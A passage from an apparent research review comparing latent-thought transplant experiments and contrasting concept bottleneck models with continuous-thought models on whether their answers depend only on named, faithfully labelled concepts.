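Liang and Pan's swaps produced the donor's answer up to 90% of the time, and the contrast with Chang and colleagues' results probably has more than one cause. Liang and Pan's small network had learned a single task, and the problems in each pair shared the number that the model still had to read from the question. Chang and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion parameters and more varied problems. Thoughts transplanted from an unrelated problem conflict with the question, which the model can still read, and it may base its answer on the question instead.

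The transplant result is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding by Aswal and colleagues that thoughts copied from another mathematics problem strongly influenced the output. They measured changes in the model's probabilities, while the 2.5% counts only changed answers. A transplant could shift the probabilities considerably without changing the most probable answer. Using both measures on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in measurement.

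Li and colleagues give another reason not to treat the sequence of thoughts as a sequence of steps. They also measured how removing one thought changed the answer the model would give if stopped at each later thought. In written reasoning, a change to one step mostly affected the next. In the continuous-thought models, the effect often skipped several thoughts, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last one.

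### What each design guarantees

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements for explaining a model through concepts. The model's answer must depend on the input only through the concepts, and each concept's name must match what the concept represents in the model. The paper's proof that people can check such an explanation efficiently relies on both requirements.

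| | Concept bottleneck model | Continuous-thought model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the answer can depend on | Only the scores, unless there is a side channel | The thoughts and the question |
| Where the names come from | Labels used in training | A readout applied after training |
| How a name can mislead | The score also contains other information | The readout shows an unused concept or misses a used one |

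A strict bottleneck meets the first requirement by design, but leakage can violate the second. A continuous-thought model guarantees neither, and its thoughts have no names until someone applies a probe or a lens. These tools have the same problems here as in an ordinary transformer.

The concept labels used to train a bottleneck can be wrong. Some newer designs replace human labels with scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that these scores may not reflect which concepts are present in a particular image. A model trained on them could then learn an inaccurate "red wing" score.

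A bottleneck makes its labels easier to test, because researchers know where each concept should be and can replace its score with the true value, as Parisini and colleagues did. A latent thought usually has no known correct value to insert. Liang and Pan could run a comparable test only because they had designed a task in which every intermediate value was known.
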